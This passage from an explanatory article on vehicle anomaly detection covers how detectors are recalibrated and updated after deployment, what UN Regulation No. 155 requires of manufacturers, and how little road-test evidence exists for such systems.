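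Recalibrating on normal data from the new source works better. When Hegde and colleagues recomputed the averages and thresholds this way, F1 recovered to between 0.66 and 0.88, except on one dataset, where it was 0.15. This still requires a recording of normal data from each model of car, and perhaps from each car, because results varied widely between identical trucks in EngineAD. Khandelwal and Shreejith couldn't evaluate their autoencoder on the Kia Soul because its dataset has too little normal traffic to train the model and set a threshold.

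### Updating without learning the fault

A car's data also changes after it leaves the factory. A software update can add identifiers or alter their timing, and a new driver may brake later than the last. Wear changes the data more slowly. If a tyre with a radius of 32 cm loses 6 mm of tread, it turns about 2% faster at the same road speed. At 30 metres per second, the wheel speed then reads 0.57 metres per second too high. The two-speed autoencoder would give this harmless difference a score of 0.16, twice that of the normal reading (20, 20.4).

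The simplest update keeps the model and moves the threshold, for example to the level that 99% of the past hour's scores fall below. This adapts to snow within minutes, but also to faults just as quickly. Once a faulty sensor has produced high scores for more than 36 seconds, which is 1% of an hour, the threshold rises into the range of those scores and most of the alarms stop.

Leaving flagged windows out of the update prevents this, but the detector then never learns that snow is normal, because every snowy window is flagged and excluded. A bearing that wears out slowly may also stay just below the threshold, so its readings enter the training data and the model gradually learns to treat them as normal. No threshold can separate the bearing from the tyre, since both change slowly, even though only the tyre's change is harmless.

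Information from outside the car can separate them. A mechanic who has just inspected the car can confirm that its data are normal, so a service visit is a good time to retrain. A known software update is also a good time, provided that the manufacturer has tested the new version. Comparing scores between cars helps too, because a failing sensor affects only one car's scores, while the first snowfall raises those of every car in the region.

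Small models can be retrained in the car. *ATHENA* describes its LSTM as light enough to train on board, and slow training would not delay its rule-based detection. Larger models need a server, which raises a privacy problem because driving data must be sent to it. *CANMentor* (2026) proposes using a small model in each car for immediate decisions and a large language model in the cloud to help train it. The car generates substitute samples from selected messages, sends them to the large model, and later trains its own model on the scores that come back. Decisions do not have to wait for the cloud, and the original messages stay in the car, but the small model may also learn the large one's mistakes.

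Updating can't remove a more basic limit: an attacker who keeps the readings consistent with normal behaviour may go unnoticed.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicles in the countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a management system to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks, including those on cars already sold, and must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. Each vehicle type must also have measures that detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and provide data for investigating attacks.

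The regulation lets manufacturers choose the detection method. It doesn't mention LSTMs or any other kind of model, and it sets no maximum false positive rate or detection delay. Its annex of threats and countermeasures requires measures to detect denial-of-service attacks and recover from them, but only recommends that manufacturers "should" consider measures to detect malicious messages inside the vehicle. A list of permitted identifiers with timing limits might therefore satisfy an authority as well as a neural network would. Manufacturers have to justify their choice with a risk assessment and tests.

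The regulation concerns attacks, so it gives companies no reason to install a detector for worn bearings or falling oil pressure. It also isn't evidence that any detector works, since a company can comply without publishing how many alarms its cars raise or how many of those alarms are false.

### Evidence from vehicles in use

Solaas and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none of the models in their review had been tested in a real-world setting. Companies do sell such systems, but they can do so without publishing false alarm rates. The review lists Garrett Motion and ETAS as developers of detectors for Ethernet, which some newer cars use alongside the CAN bus.

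Newer studies come closer to testing detectors on the road. Khandelwal and Shreejith ran theirs on a development board meant to imitate a car's control unit, but fed it recorded messages. EngineAD used real faults, but the researchers ran the detectors afterwards, so no driver or mechanic received an alarm.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System* (2026) summarises a study by Zhang, Mao and Feng that places the detector at the roadside instead of in the car. Their data include 278 pairs of real vehicle trajectories from Ann Arbor, Michigan. For attacks that interfere with timing, the detector was 100% accurate when it analysed complete recordings and 96% accurate when it decided as the data arrived, with an average lead time of 1.4 seconds. For attacks on radio messages, its live accuracy was 93%. The summary does not separate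 missed attacks from false alarms, and 278 pairs are far too few to estimate how often a roadside unit would raise a false alarm in a day of traffic.

A fleet could supply that number quickly. If 1,000 cars each ran a detector silently for an hour a day, without affecting the driving, they would produce 1,000 hours of data every day, more than three times the 300 hours needed to show a rate below one false alarm in 100 hours. Recall would take longer to measure because real attacks are so rare that even a large fleet might record none in a year. Engineers would still have to stage attacks and faults on test vehicles.
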